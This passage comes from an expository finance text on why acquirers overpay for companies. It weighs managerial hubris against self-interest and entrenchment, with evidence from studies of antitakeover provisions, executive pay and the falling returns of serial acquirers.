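If the left side is negative, the acquirer is overbidding. Suppose a deal would bring the acquirer $500m and failure would cost it $200m. At an 80% chance of closing, the expected profit is 0.8 × $500m − 0.2 × $200m = $360m. If the acquirer adds $100m to the premium and this raises the chance to 82%, its expected profit falls to 0.82 × $400m − 0.18 × $200m = $292m. The deal is still good for the acquirer's owners, but the higher premium has reduced their expected profit by $68m. Raising the premium would have increased expected profit only if it had lifted the chance of closing to more than 93%.

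de Bodt and colleagues applied the test to 1,935 completed US deals between listed companies from 1994 to 2014, with an average premium of 42%. They estimated each deal's chance of success from facts such as the target's size and defences, and used the announcement return, divided by that chance, as the acquirer's profit. Most versions of the test rejected profit-maximizing bids at the 1% level, and the direction of the error was overbidding.

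This evidence is more robust than an average announcement return because it depends mainly on how the return changes with the premium. Bad news about the acquirer's own business biases the test only if the news is worse when premiums are higher. That could happen if struggling companies bid more desperately, so the researchers repeated the test on deals that seemed to reveal little private information and still found overbidding.

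The causes are less clear. Among 805 deals with enough data on governance, overbidding was greater when the acquirer had performed well in the past, which fits hubris, and when the chief executive was hard to remove, which fits self-interest. Chief executives who more often said "I" rather than "we", used as a measure of narcissism, seemed to overbid more, but with only 174 deals the result was not statistically significant.

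The researchers found no overbidding in 545 failed bids. One would expect this if the losers had allowed for the winner's curse and the winners had not. But self-interested managers would also outbid more careful rivals, so this comparison can't distinguish between the two motives.

### Why the motive matters

Giving managers more shares should discourage self-interested acquisitions, because managers then bear more of the loss. It does much less to prevent acquisitions driven by hubris, because managers who believe in a deal already think they are serving shareholders, and a larger stake gives them one more reason to go ahead.

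The media company Viacom's purchase of Paramount in 1994 is an extreme case. Hietala, Kaplan and Robinson, in *What is the Price of Hubris?*, estimate that Viacom overpaid by more than $2bn. Its chief executive owned about three-quarters of the company and so bore roughly $1.5bn of the loss himself, which means the usual conflict between managers and shareholders can hardly explain the overpayment. Hietala and colleagues think he may have been overconfident, or may have gained large private benefits from controlling Paramount.

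The better remedy for hubris is someone who can disagree with the chief executive and stop the deal. Malmendier and Tate recommend an independent board for this reason. *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence* likewise treats limits on a chief executive's discretion and a wider range of views on the board as possible checks on overconfidence. Directors could also require managers to lower their valuations to allow for the winner's curse, and by more when there are more rival bidders. This would help managers who make honest mistakes, but those who want a larger firm anyway could raise their synergy estimates to offset the reduction.

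Debt may restrain both empire-builders and overconfident managers. It commits cash that empire-builders would otherwise spend, and it leaves overconfident managers more dependent on issuing shares they consider undervalued.

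## What shows that managers buy companies for their own benefit?

Unlike overconfident managers, self-interested ones will make a deal that they expect to harm shareholders if they benefit from it themselves. Researchers can't observe this motive directly, so they study what managers gain from acquisitions and whether managers with less to fear from shareholders make worse deals.

Suppose a chief executive owns a fraction h of the company. A deal costs all shareholders together L, and it brings the chief executive private benefits worth G, such as higher pay, more power or a safer job. The chief executive gains overall if

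G > h × L

Chief executives of large companies usually own a small fraction of the shares. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) cites a sample of large US companies in which 90% of chief executives owned less than 5%. If a chief executive owns 1% of a $5bn company and a deal reduces its value by 4%, shareholders lose $200m, but the chief executive loses only $2m of that. A pay rise of $500,000 a year for five years would total $2.5m, which is more than the chief executive's loss.

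In Jensen's free cash flow theory, managers with spare cash can act on this incentive because they don't have to persuade outside investors to fund an acquisition.

### What acquisitions do for a chief executive's pay

Chief executives were better off in three-quarters of the mergers that left their own shareholders worse off, according to *Decoupling CEO Wealth and Firm Performance* (Harford and Li, 2007). After a merger, a chief executive's wealth rose when the shares did well but no longer fell when they did badly. At companies with stronger boards, however, chief executives' pay still fell when the shares did badly.

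Harford and Li also found that chief executives received no such reward for large capital expenditures. Building a factory enlarges a company just as an acquisition does, so a general link between pay and size can't fully explain the result. A chief executive who wanted higher pay therefore had a reason to buy companies rather than build factories.

Bargeron and Denis (2021), in *Acquisitions and CEO Compensation Changes*, summarize two studies. Grinstein and Hribar (2004) found that chief executives received higher bonuses for completing acquisitions between 1993 and 1999. Those with more power over their boards got larger bonuses, but the size of the bonus did not depend on how the deal performed. Yim (2013) found that acquisitions between 1993 and 2007 led to large, permanent pay rises, and that younger chief executives made more acquisitions. Younger chief executives have more to gain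 from a permanent rise because they can collect it for longer. Ignoring interest, an extra $300,000 a year is worth $3m over ten years but only $900,000 over three.

These findings concern what companies paid their executives, so none of them rests on announcement returns alone. Share prices matter only for judging whether shareholders gained or lost. But a pay rise after a deal does not prove that the chief executive made the deal to get it. A larger company may be harder to run, and its board may have to pay more to keep a good manager.

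Bargeron and Denis challenge the self-interest account more directly. They studied US companies from 1993 to 2018 and counted acquisitions worth at least 5% of the acquirer's market value. Between 1993 and 2005, chief executives' pay grew by 8.4 percentage points more in years with an acquisition than in other years. Between 2006 and 2018 there was almost no difference.

The change seems to come from how acquirers paid for their deals. Chief executives' pay rose only after all-share deals, which fell from 23% of acquisitions in the first period to 6% in the second. Most of the extra pay also came as shares and options. A chief executive with power over the board would presumably prefer a higher salary, which carries less risk.

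Bargeron and Denis suggest that paying the acquirer's chief executive more in shares reassures the target's owners, who may fear that the acquirer is buying their company with overpriced shares. It reassures them because the chief executive will also lose money if the price falls. But shares are a riskier form of pay than salary, so the board has to raise total pay to get the chief executive to accept them.

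The details fit this explanation fairly well. Rises after share deals were larger when the acquirer or the deal was riskier, and when the chief executive had little at stake in the share price beforehand. They were not larger at companies with weak governance, and they were smaller where the chief executive had more influence over the board, by one measure of that influence.

This weakens the case that pay drives acquisitions today, but it doesn't overturn the older findings. In Harford and Li's 1993 to 2000 sample, 73% of the deals involved payment in shares, so both studies could be right about the 1990s and disagree only about the reason. Fu, Lin and Officer (2013) attribute the same pattern to self-interest, arguing that chief executives of overvalued companies make share-financed acquisitions to receive large grants of shares. Also, Bargeron and Denis's main comparison covers pay in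 the year of the announcement, so it would miss a rise that came a few years later, once the company had grown.

### Managers who are hard to remove

A hostile bidder who wins control of a company can dismiss its managers, which gives them a reason to keep the share price up. Antitakeover provisions weaken that threat. With a staggered board, for example, only some directors face election each year, so a bidder can't replace the majority at one meeting. A poison pill lets the other shareholders buy new shares at a discount once a bidder's stake passes a set level, which makes the takeover far more expensive.

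If managers make bad acquisitions for their own benefit, those better protected from takeovers should make worse ones. *Corporate Governance and Acquirer Returns* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2007) tests this prediction. The 2005 version covers 3,333 completed acquisitions by 1,268 US companies between 1990 and 2003 and counts how many of 24 antitakeover provisions each acquirer had.

| Protection | Difference in five-day announcement return |
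|---|---|
| One more of the 24 provisions | −0.11 points |
| One more of the six strongest provisions | −0.33 points |
| A staggered board | −0.52 points |

An acquirer with ten more provisions than another would be expected to earn an announcement return about 1 percentage point lower, or $56m less per deal for the average acquirer. The average announcement return in the sample was only +0.2%, so a difference of this size is enough to turn an average gain into a loss.

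These estimates control for the acquirer's size, valuation, debt, free cash flow and recent share performance, as well as the type of target, the means of payment and the relative size of the deal. The effect of the provisions remained in further tests, in which Masulis and colleagues controlled for competition in the acquirer's industry, the chief executive's incentives, large institutional shareholders and the make-up of the board.

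Managers who plan to build an empire may adopt takeover defences first. To check this, the researchers kept only companies that had listed before 1990, most of whose defences dated from the 1980s, and found an even stronger effect. Bad managers might also both entrench themselves and choose poor targets. Companies with higher profits in the three years before a deal did get better market reactions, but the effect of the defences remained after allowing for this. Neither test rules out lasting differences between companies that adopted many defences in the 1980s and those that did not.

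Two other results fit the self-interest account. Acquirers did better in competitive industries, where waste is more dangerous, and when the chief executive was not also chairman. The chief executive's own stake, the h in the inequality above, should matter too, but across 2,522 deals neither shareholdings nor pay in shares and options had a significant effect on announcement returns. Some earlier researchers had found the expected relation.

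Even if the effect is real, acquisitions can explain little of the harm that some economists attribute to antitakeover provisions. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2003) found that companies with very few provisions outperformed those with very many by 8.5% a year. Highly protected companies make about 0.2 acquisitions a year, so a loss of 1% on each comes to about 0.2% a year.

The study measures deal quality only by the announcement return, which may also reflect bad news about the acquirer's existing business. Protected companies tend to be older, so investors may take an acquisition by one as a sign that it has stopped growing.

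### High prices or poor targets?

Harford, Humphery-Jenner and Powell (2012), in *The sources of value destruction in acquisitions by entrenched managers*, looked at more than announcement returns. They studied 3,935 acquisitions between 1990 and 2005 and classed managers as entrenched if their company had at least ten of the 24 provisions. The comparison group was companies with fewer than ten provisions and no staggered board.

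| Average | Entrenched | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Acquirer's announcement return | −0.04% | +0.84% |
| Combined return, acquirer and public target | +0.11% | +1.68% |
| Premium over the price 35 days earlier | 64.5% | 72.5% |
| Private companies as a share of targets | 32% | 39% |
| Return on assets above industry average, before the deal | 4.8 points | 6.3 points |
| Return on assets above industry average, three years after | 3.6 points | 5.8 points |

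Entrenched managers paid lower premiums, but their targets also seem to have been worth less to the acquirer. For instance, an acquirer that pays a premium of $35m for $20m of synergy loses $15m, while one that pays $45m for $50m of synergy gains $5m. Consistent with this, higher estimated premiums were associated with lower announcement returns among entrenched acquirers, but not significantly among the others.

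The profit figures point the same way, though less firmly than the table suggests. Return on assets, relative to the industry, fell by 1.25 points at entrenched acquirers and by 0.49 points in the comparison group, but the difference is not statistically significant. Entrenched companies were also less profitable to begin with. Harford and colleagues controlled for earlier profitability in a regression on 531 mergers and found that acquirers in the comparison group did 1.4 points better than the rest afterwards, or 1.7 points with further controls. Both estimates were significant. To limit the influence of news about the acquirer's own prospects, the researchers also repeated their tests on announcement returns without each company's first acquisition, and their conclusions did not change.

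Hubris could also explain the results so far, since managers who overrate their abilities will see synergies that aren't there. How an acquirer pays is better evidence of self-interest. An acquirer that buys a private company with shares may gain a large new shareholder who watches its managers closely, and the managers can avoid this by paying in cash.

Entrenched managers used shares to buy a private company in 6% of their acquisitions, compared with 10% in the other group. The gap remained after controls for size, cash flow and debt. When they used shares to buy public companies, they were also less likely to choose a target with a shareholder who owned 5% or more. Managers who sincerely believed in their deals would have no obvious reason to avoid a watchful new shareholder in their own company. This evidence comes from the terms of the deals and doesn't depend on share prices. Harford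 and colleagues acknowledge, however, that they can't prove what the managers intended.

Jensen's theory of free cash flow has less support in these samples. Masulis and colleagues found that free cash flow had no significant effect on announcement returns. Harford and colleagues found a weakly positive effect, whereas the theory predicts a negative one. Free cash flow may be a poor measure of the problem, since a company can have a lot of cash because it lacks good projects or because its managers are good at their jobs. The theory's prediction about debt had more support. In Harford and colleagues' sample, acquirers with a debt-to-assets ratio 10 percentage points higher had announcement returns about 0.3 percentage points higher.

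### Does protection cause bad acquisitions?

Companies choose their own antitakeover provisions, so a correlation between protection and poor deals need not mean that one causes the other. Carline and Gogineni (2021), in *Antitakeover provisions and investment in mergers and acquisitions*, found signs that companies strengthen their defences before they start buying. About 35% of companies about to make their first bid in the sample had added a provision since the last survey, compared with 30% in other cases.

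To isolate the effect of protection itself, the researchers needed something that influences a company's provisions but has no other connection to its acquisitions. They used the provisions of two groups of companies in other industries: those that had first listed in the same year, and those with headquarters in the same state. Such companies would have faced a similar legal climate or received similar legal advice. The method has two steps:

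1. Predict each company's number of provisions from the average numbers in the two groups, three years before the year in question.
2. Estimate how acquisitions vary with this predicted number instead of the actual one.

Carline and Gogineni used a sample from 1993 to 2012 that included 5,512 bids. They found no relation between protection and announcement returns when they measured protection by the actual number of provisions. When they used the predicted number, moving a company from the bottom quarter of the range of protection to the top quarter raised its announcement return by 2.1 percentage points. It also reduced the company's chance of bidding in a given year by 5.2 percentage points, compared with an average chance of about 20%.

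Their explanation is that managers who feel secure are more willing to take risks that benefit shareholders. The improvement appeared only when acquirers bought companies in their own industry, which is riskier for managers because it ties their fortunes more closely to that industry.

This result contradicts the claim that protection makes acquisitions worse, but deal quality is again measured only by the announcement return. The method also assumes that the two groups' provisions are related to a company's acquisitions only through the company's own provisions. The year a company listed, or the state where it has its headquarters, might be related to its acquisitions in other ways. An effect of 2.1 points is also surprisingly large when the average announcement return is close to zero.

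Investors expect fewer bids from protected companies, so surprise could explain part of the higher return, but it can't explain much. Suppose the announcement raises the chance of a deal to 90%. If investors had put the chance at 20% beforehand, the share price would move by 70% of the deal's NPV. If they had put it at 15%, the price would move by 75%.

Other studies using the actual number of provisions have found conflicting results. Several found no link with announcement returns, one found a weak negative link only in concentrated industries, and a study of German acquirers found a positive link. Carline and Gogineni suspect that timing explains some of the disagreement. They measured provisions a year before the bid, while Masulis et al. and Harford et al. measured them in the year of the bid. A company that added defences just before a bad acquisition would therefore count as more protected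 in the older studies.

### Deals that suit managers

Some types of acquisition appeal more obviously to managers than to shareholders. In *Do Managerial Objectives Drive Bad Acquisitions?*, Morck, Shleifer and Vishny (1990) identified two: buying a company in another industry and buying a fast-growing one. Both tended to hurt the acquirer's shareholders, judging by announcement returns.

Buying into another industry reduces risk. If two equally large businesses each have a yearly volatility of 30% and their results are unrelated, the combined company has a volatility of 30% ÷ √2, or about 21%. Shareholders can get the same reduction without paying a premium by holding shares in both companies, but managers can't, because their job and much of their wealth depend on one company. Buying a fast-growing target may also let the managers of a mature company keep expanding.

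Later samples only partly support this idea. In Harford and colleagues' study, 40% of entrenched acquirers' deals were diversifying, compared with 36% in the other group. But after the researchers controlled for other features of the deals, diversifying acquisitions had about the same announcement returns as others. Masulis and colleagues found lower returns for diversifying acquisitions, but the difference was not statistically significant. Entrenched managers also didn't seem to prefer growth. Their public targets had a median Tobin's q of 1.2, compared with 1.6 for the other group's targets. Tobin's q is a rough guide to how much growth investors expect.

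Gormley and Matsa (2016) found stronger evidence by studying state laws that made takeovers harder. Most managers did not choose these laws, which makes them a better test than company provisions. According to Carline and Gogineni's summary, managers protected by the laws made more acquisitions that reduced risk and may have destroyed value.

### The quiet life

Bertrand and Mullainathan had used the same kind of law and reached a very different conclusion. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 US states passed laws that made a hostile bidder wait three to five years before merging with its target or selling the target's assets, unless the target's board had agreed beforehand. Since bidders often planned to repay their loans by selling assets, the delay gave the target's managers something close to a veto.

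These laws applied to companies incorporated in a state, wherever their factories were. Consider two factories in New York, one belonging to a company incorporated in Delaware and the other to a company incorporated in California. Delaware passed its law in 1988. The law's effect on, say, wages is then

(change at the Delaware company's factory) − (change at the California company's factory)

Both factories face the same local economy, so the subtraction removes its effect. Bertrand and Mullainathan applied this comparison to more than 220,000 yearly factory records from 1976 to 1995.

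Companies with protected managers both built and bought fewer plants, whereas empire-building would have led them to add more. The chance that a plant was new to its company in a given year fell by 1 to 2 percentage points, from about 6.5%. Companies also closed or sold fewer plants, which roughly offset the drop in additions, so their size did not change significantly. The estimated effect on the number of plants was −0.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of about −4% to +2%, which makes rapid expansion unlikely.

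The managers seem to have served themselves in other ways. Wages rose by about 1% for production workers and 4% for office staff. Employment in head offices and other supporting offices grew by roughly 10%, the only sign of empire-building that Bertrand and Mullainathan found. Productivity fell, and the return on capital dropped by 0.8 percentage points from an average of 21%. They conclude that the typical manager prefers a quiet life, without having to confront unions over closures or start difficult new projects.

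This is the strongest evidence against empire-building as a general account of managers, and it does not rely on announcement returns. However, Gormley and Matsa's findings contradict it, and other researchers have criticized using these laws to measure protection from takeovers. The evidence also covers only companies with manufacturing plants, though a check of those companies' total assets found no expansion elsewhere.

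The quiet life is nevertheless compatible with bad acquisitions by a minority. Bertrand and Mullainathan point out that anyone who studies acquisitions will see too many empire-builders, because managers who prefer a quiet life rarely buy anything. In an invented example, 90 of 100 companies have cautious managers and 10 have empire-builders:

| Acquisitions per year | Before the law | After the law |
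|---|---|---|
| 90 cautious managers | 18 | 9 |
| 10 empire-builders | 10 | 14 |
| Total | 28 | 23 |
| Empire-builders' share | 36% | 61% |

In this example, protected managers make fewer acquisitions, as Bertrand and Mullainathan found, but the average acquisition is worse, as Masulis and colleagues found. The example would still conflict with the results of Carline and Gogineni, who found that protected managers made fewer but better acquisitions.

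## Is a long series of acquisitions a sign of empire-building?

Announcement returns tend to fall over a series of acquisitions, and this pattern can arise under competent managers who serve their owners as well as under empire-builders. A long series raises suspicion because a manager who wants a larger company for its own sake will keep buying, and the suspicion grows if investors like each deal less than the one before.

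### How far returns fall

Fuller, Netter and Stegemoller (2002), in *What Do Returns to Acquiring Firms Tell Us?*, studied 539 US companies, excluding banks and utilities, that completed at least five acquisitions within three years between 1990 and 2000. They subtracted the market's return from the acquirer's over five days, because the period normally used to estimate a company's expected return would have included its earlier acquisitions.

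| Target | First deal | Fifth and later deals |
|---|---|---|
| Public | −0.9% | −1.7% |
| Private | +3.2% | +0.7% |
| Subsidiary | +3.6% | +1.6% |
| All targets | +2.7% | +0.5% |

With controls for payment, relative size and industry, the fifth and later purchases of private companies and subsidiaries still earned about 2 percentage points less than the second to fourth. For public targets the difference was 1.3 points and not statistically significant.

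Fuller and colleagues suspected that companies negotiate less well, or find less synergy, when they buy many targets quickly. To check this, they looked at acquirers that announced purchases of two or more private companies on the same day. The combined announcement return was 2.8%, less than twice the 2.1% average for buying a single private company.

Billett and Qian (2008), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Born or Made?*, followed individual chief executives and found that their first deals had announcement returns of about zero, while their later ones had negative returns. Chief executives whose earlier deals had gone well were more likely to buy again, but their earlier success did not prevent losses on later deals. Billett and Qian argue that chief executives overlook the part luck played in a good first deal and become overconfident. Petmezas and Doukas (2007), in *Acquisitions, Overconfident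 Managers and Self-attribution Bias*, drew the same conclusion from the lower returns of companies that made five or more deals in three years. If they are right, a long series of poor deals is a sign of hubris that grew with success, not evidence that managers were knowingly serving themselves.

Part of the fall in returns over a series of acquisitions could also come from which managers keep buying. Suppose all managers are equally good and their deals have an average announcement return of zero, but luck raises the return on half of their first deals by 3% and lowers it on the other half by 3%. If only the lucky half buy again, their returns average 3% on the first deal and zero on later ones, even though their judgement hasn't changed.

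The announcement return on one deal probably has little effect on whether a company makes another. *Acquirer Types and M&A Puzzles* (Macias, Rau and Stouraitis, 2022) examined 30,564 acquisitions by companies that had made at least two, and found that the announcement return on a company's previous deal had no significant effect on whether it stopped buying.

### What each explanation predicts

Economists have proposed at least six reasons why returns might be low or falling in a long series:

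| Explanation | Returns over the series | Other signs to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Growing hubris | Fall, possibly below zero | More buying after early successes |
| Self-interest | Low from the start | Worse deals where owners have little control |
| Fewer good targets | Fall towards zero | Buying stops when good targets run out |
| Temporary overvaluation | Fall while the shares are overpriced | Bursts of deals paid for in shares |
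| Learning | Fall as managers bid more closely | Shorter gaps between deals |
| Anticipation | Fall as investors come to expect deals | No decline in the quality of the deals |

Self-interest is the explanation closest to empire-building, but it doesn't require returns to fall from one acquisition to the next. A manager who gains from size has as much reason to overpay for the first target as for the tenth, so returns would fall only if the manager also bought the best targets first.

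Klasa and Stegemoller (2007) attributed series of takeovers to changes in a company's opportunities. On this view, a company starts buying when new opportunities appear and stops when it has used them up. If it takes the best targets first, each deal will be worth less than the last, but a manager who serves the owners will stop before the next deal's value falls below zero. Negative returns late in a series would therefore need another explanation.

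In Fuller and colleagues' sample, acquirers had negative returns late in the series only when they bought public targets. On fifth and later deals for public targets, they lost 0.4% when they paid in cash and 2.6% when they paid in shares. A 2.6% fall is within the usual range for a share issue alone, so even these negative returns are weak evidence of bad purchases.

### Why a competent manager's returns may fall

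In a theoretical paper, *Learning, hubris and corporate serial acquisitions* (2009), Aktas, de Bodt and Roll argued that falling returns are not enough to establish hubris. They showed that returns should also fall if chief executives are rational and learn from experience.

An invented example shows one way this can happen. Each target would bring the acquirer $80m of synergy. Sellers hold private auctions, so investors hear of a bid only if it wins, and each $1m of premium adds one percentage point to the chance of winning. If the manager puts the synergy at V and offers a premium of P (both in millions), the expected profit is

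(P ÷ 100) × (V − P)

The expected gain is highest when the premium, P, is half of V. A new manager doesn't trust the $80m estimate of V and deducts $40m in case it is wrong. The manager then offers a premium of $20m, wins 20% of the auctions and gains $60m on each win. With experience, the manager stops making the deduction, offers $40m, wins 40% of the auctions and gains $40m on each win.

The gain on each completed deal has fallen by a third, but the owners are better off because their expected gain per auction has risen from 0.2 × $60m = $12m to 0.4 × $40m = $16m. With one auction every six months, the average gap between completed deals also shrinks from 30 months to 15.

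The same formula applies to other kinds of manager. A manager who overestimates a target's synergy at $120m will offer a premium of $60m. The premium is the same for someone who knows that the synergy is only $80m but would personally value the larger firm at another $40m.

| Manager | Gain per completed deal | Months between deals | Owners' expected gain per auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, gaining experience | $60m, then $40m | 30, then 15 | $12m, then $16m |
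| Overconfident, learning from mistakes | $20m, then $40m | 10, then 15 | $12m, then $16m |
| Increasingly overconfident | $40m, then $20m | 15, then 10 | $16m, then $12m |
| Wants a larger firm | $20m throughout | 10 throughout | $12m throughout |

The time between deals can therefore help to distinguish a rational manager from an overconfident one if both are learning, because it shortens for the rational manager and lengthens for the overconfident one. But a manager who is becoming more overconfident has falling returns and faster deals, just as the rational manager does. These two differ in the owners' gain per auction, which outsiders can't calculate because they don't see the lost auctions. The empire-builder's returns, unlike theirs, don't fall.

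Companies need time to absorb what they buy. In *Learning from repetitive acquisitions* (2013), Aktas, de Bodt and Roll used the time between deals from 1992 to 2009 to weigh the benefits of experience, which should shorten the gaps, against the difficulty of integrating many businesses, which should lengthen them.

They had already found some support for the learning explanation in *Corporate serial acquisitions* (2007). Returns fell from deal to deal on average, but they rose among chief executives who seemed prone to hubris and fell among those who seemed rational, a statistically significant difference. This is hard to reconcile with Billett and Qian's view that overconfidence grows with each deal. In *Serial acquirer bidding* (2011), a later test on large US public targets, they found that both kinds of chief executive considered investors' reactions to earlier deals when they bid again.

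These results depend on correctly classifying chief executives as rational or prone to hubris, which is difficult from outside. Even so, they suggest that falling returns are a poor sign of hubris, and they do not support reading them as a sign of empire-building.

### Deals that investors already expect

Returns may also fall because investors have already priced in later deals. In an early study described by Fuller and colleagues, Schipper and Thompson (1983) looked at 55 companies that had started acquisition programmes between 1952 and 1968. The companies' shares beat the market by 13% in the year up to and including the announcement of the programme, but reacted little to the individual purchases that followed. Malatesta and Thompson (1985) reanalysed the data and found significant reactions to the later purchases, so investors had not priced them in completely.

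Macias and colleagues studied anticipation in 55,482 acquisitions by 8,640 listed US companies between 1989 and 2018. Unlike most researchers, they included very small deals. They grouped acquisitions into a block if each came within 407 days of the one before. Each year, they sorted companies into four types based on the number of deals, number of blocks and pace of buying over the previous five years.

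| Type | Pattern of buying | Share of acquirers | Share of deals | Chance of a deal next year after one this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loners | One or two deals | 46% | 11% | 32% |
| Occasional acquirers | Scattered deals | 26% | 17% | 45% |
| Sprinters | Short bursts | 10% | 12% | 58% |
| Marathoners | Almost continuous | 18% | 60% | 73% |

Investors can therefore expect a marathoner to buy again soon. To correct for this, Macias and colleagues used a formula in which λ is the number of deals that investors expect in a year and V is the value of each deal to the acquirer's owners:

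1. Before any announcement, the share price already includes λ × V for the expected deals.
2. The announcement rules out a year with no deals. If the number of deals follows a Poisson distribution, the expected number rises to λ ÷ (1 − e^−λ).
3. The acquirer's value therefore changes by V × λ ÷ (e^λ − 1).
4. To recover V, multiply the observed change by (e^λ − 1) ÷ λ.

Suppose investors expect an acquirer to make two deals a year, each adding $10m to its value, so its share price already includes $20m. After an announcement, the expected number of deals rises from 2 to 2.31, so the acquirer's value rises by only $3.1m. Multiplying this by (e² − 1) ÷ 2, or about 3.2, recovers the full $10m.

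The correction makes a large difference for marathoners:

| Marathoner's deal | Average announcement return | Average after correction |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.42% | 0.53% |
| Second to fourth | 0.25% | 0.84% |
| Fifth to ninth | 0.29% | 1.39% |
| Tenth to fifteenth | 0.22% | 1.32% |
| Sixteenth and later | 0.17% | 1.88% |

For the other types, corrected returns on relatively large deals still fell. Sprinters, for example, earned 1.2% on their first large deal and 0.3% on their fifth to ninth. Macias and colleagues suggest this decline may be why these companies eventually stop buying. The published version, *Solving Serial Acquirer Puzzles* (2025), also concludes that returns decline for other acquirers but not for the most frequent ones.

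The finding on marathoners depends heavily on the correction. Their uncorrected returns fell by more than half, while the average multiplier rose from 1.4 for the first deal to 19 for the sixteenth and later. The multiplier is also very sensitive to λ, rising from about 13 if investors expect four deals a year to 29 if they expect five. It also magnifies any random movements in the share price.

Macias and colleagues assume that investors expect future deals to be worth as much as the current one, which excludes the possibility that investors expect a company's deals to get worse. They tested the assumption with 10,000 simulations in which the value of deals varied at random, and their average multiplier hardly changed. But the random values were centred on the current deal's return, so the test provides little evidence about what happens when investors expect deal values to decline steadily.

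The formula also assumes that investors learn from an announcement only that the year will include at least one deal. If deals arrive at random times, a purchase today doesn't make another one later in the year less likely. At two deals a year, the chance of one in any three trading days is only about 2%, so almost all of the $10m should be news to investors when the deal is announced. The full correction is right only if each announced deal mostly takes the place of one that investors already expected. Anticipation probably explains some of the fall in marathoners' returns, but the corrected figures may greatly overstate how much.

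### Bursts of buying

Morillon (2021), in *Serial acquirers and decreasing returns*, studied when returns fall during a series of acquisitions. He added a fifth type, joggers, to an earlier version of Macias and colleagues' classification of acquirers, to cover companies that buy repeatedly but selectively. Returns fell mainly within blocks of closely spaced deals. Over a whole series, they followed a sawtooth pattern with a gradual downward trend. Companies that bought in quick bursts drove the decline, while the most active acquirers showed none, even without correcting for investors' anticipation of their deals.

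Announcement returns that fall over a series of deals and recover after a pause are hard to explain by steadily growing hubris or a permanent shortage of good targets, since neither would improve during the pause. Temporary overvaluation fits better, because a company may buy quickly while its shares are overpriced and stop when the price falls. A pause also gives managers time to absorb earlier purchases. Anticipation could produce the same pattern, since the next deal will surprise investors who have seen none for more than a year.

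Morillon found evidence consistent with overvaluation, learning and conflicts between managers and owners. Managers' self-interest may therefore contribute to the fall in returns during a burst of acquisitions, but the sawtooth pattern in returns alone doesn't show that it does.

### Acquirers that are consistently good or bad

If self-interested managers make poor deals from the start, a company's average return over many deals should be better evidence of empire-building than the trend in its returns. Golubov, Yawson and Zhang (2015) found large and lasting differences in announcement returns between US serial acquirers. A constant level of return estimated for each company accounted for 46% of the variation.

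Much of the 46% is a statistical artifact. If every company made two deals, giving each company its own average would account for about half of the variation even in random numbers. After the standard correction for this, the figure was 20%. That is still large, given that the usual characteristics of deals and acquirers account for less than 10%.

Karolyi, Liao and Loureiro (2025), in *Why Are Serial Acquirers Different in the US?*, tested whether these differences last and whether they exist in other countries. They used 49,239 acquisitions by 19,243 listed companies around the world between 2000 and 2018. Their main definition of a serial acquirer was a company that bought two or more targets within three years. They ranked these companies by their average return over three years, then compared the best and worst fifths on the deals that followed.

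In the United States, the best fifth of companies did 2.5 percentage points better than the worst fifth over the next year, and the gap stayed at 2 points or more over periods of up to five years. In other countries, the gap was only about 0.7 to 1.1 points. Ranking companies by the part of their returns that ordinary deal and company characteristics did not explain gave similar results.

The difference between countries came from the worst acquirers. In the following year, the worst fifth earned an average of 1.0% per deal in the United States and 3.0% elsewhere. Worldwide, the worst fifth still made 2,848 acquisitions that year, compared with 3,163 by the best fifth. The worst US acquirers were more likely to buy again than those elsewhere.

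Lasting differences between acquirers look more like empire-building than a falling trend in returns does, because the same companies keep buying after repeated poor reactions. But even the worst US acquirers had a positive average return on their later deals, so judging by announcement returns, most of them were probably not destroying much value. Karolyi and colleagues found little evidence that overconfidence or anticipation explains the differences. They point instead to the technology industry, where acquisitions are common and weak acquirers may find it easier to continue. Technology companies outside the United States showed about as much persistence in their returns as American acquirers did.

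Past returns are least useful for judging the most frequent buyers, known as marathoners. Macias and colleagues sorted each type of acquirer into thirds by average return over the previous three years. Among occasional acquirers, the best third earned 1.1% per deal in the following year and the worst third 0.5%. Among marathoners, the best third earned 0.03% and the worst third 0.24%. The researchers explain that companies can keep earning high announcement returns only if investors do not expect their deals.

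### Pace, targets and resales

The number of acquisitions is weak evidence of motive. Marathoners, which buy steadily over many years, tended to be larger and more profitable than other acquirers already when they made their first acquisition. They also spent less on their own research, so they may be buying products instead of developing them in-house. Sprinters, which make many deals in a short burst, were more likely to belong to overvalued industries and to buy during merger waves. A sudden burst of deals by a highly valued company is therefore more worrying than a steady pace, although paying with overpriced shares can also make an acquisition good for long-term owners.

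Investors can learn more from what a company buys than from how many acquisitions it makes. Marathoners bought about 14 private companies or subsidiaries for every public company, while loners bought about nine. Macias and colleagues found that deals worth both more than $100m and more than 30% of the acquirer's own value cost its owners $12.1m on average, even after the correction for anticipation. The losses came mainly from purchases of public companies. These large deals made up 11% of loners' acquisitions but only 2% of marathoners'. If a company with a long record of small purchases bids for a large public one, its record is weak evidence that the deal will be good.

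A later resale puts a price on an acquisition without relying on investors' first reaction. Most of the resales in Kaplan and Weisbach's study were at a gain, so a resale does not always indicate failure. A manager who wants a larger company has little reason to sell parts of it, so a company that regularly buys and sells businesses looks less like an empire. A company that never sells is the hardest to judge because its purchases have no resale price.

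Macias and colleagues find it hard to imagine that managers could make 100 bad acquisitions over 20 years without shareholders stepping in. That is a reasonable argument against treating every prolific buyer as an empire-builder, but it depends on shareholders noticing the damage, which they may miss when the deals are expected. By the researchers' formula, if a company was expected to make two deals a year that each cost its shareholders $10m, its market value would fall by only $3.1m when it announced one. A habitual empire-builder could therefore look like a company whose deals do little harm.

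## Do companies that make bad acquisitions become takeover targets?

In the 1980s, companies that made acquisitions investors disliked were more likely than other acquirers to receive takeover bids themselves. Robin Marris and Henry Manne had argued in the 1960s that this would happen. If managers waste money, their company is worth less than it could be, and an outsider can profit by buying it and stopping the waste, for example by reversing a bad acquisition. The threat of a takeover might therefore restrain empire-builders even when their shareholders are too scattered to act.

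### Bad bidders in the 1980s

Mitchell and Lehn (1990), in *Do Bad Bidders Become Good Targets?*, tested this idea on 1,158 US companies. They sorted the companies by what happened to them between January 1980 and July 1988. Hostile bidders, who seek control without the managers' agreement, pursued 228 companies, and friendly bidders pursued 240, including failed bids in both cases. Another 600 received no bid. Mitchell and Lehn put the remaining 90 in a separate group, mostly because they had gone bankrupt, restructured or paid a large shareholder to go away.

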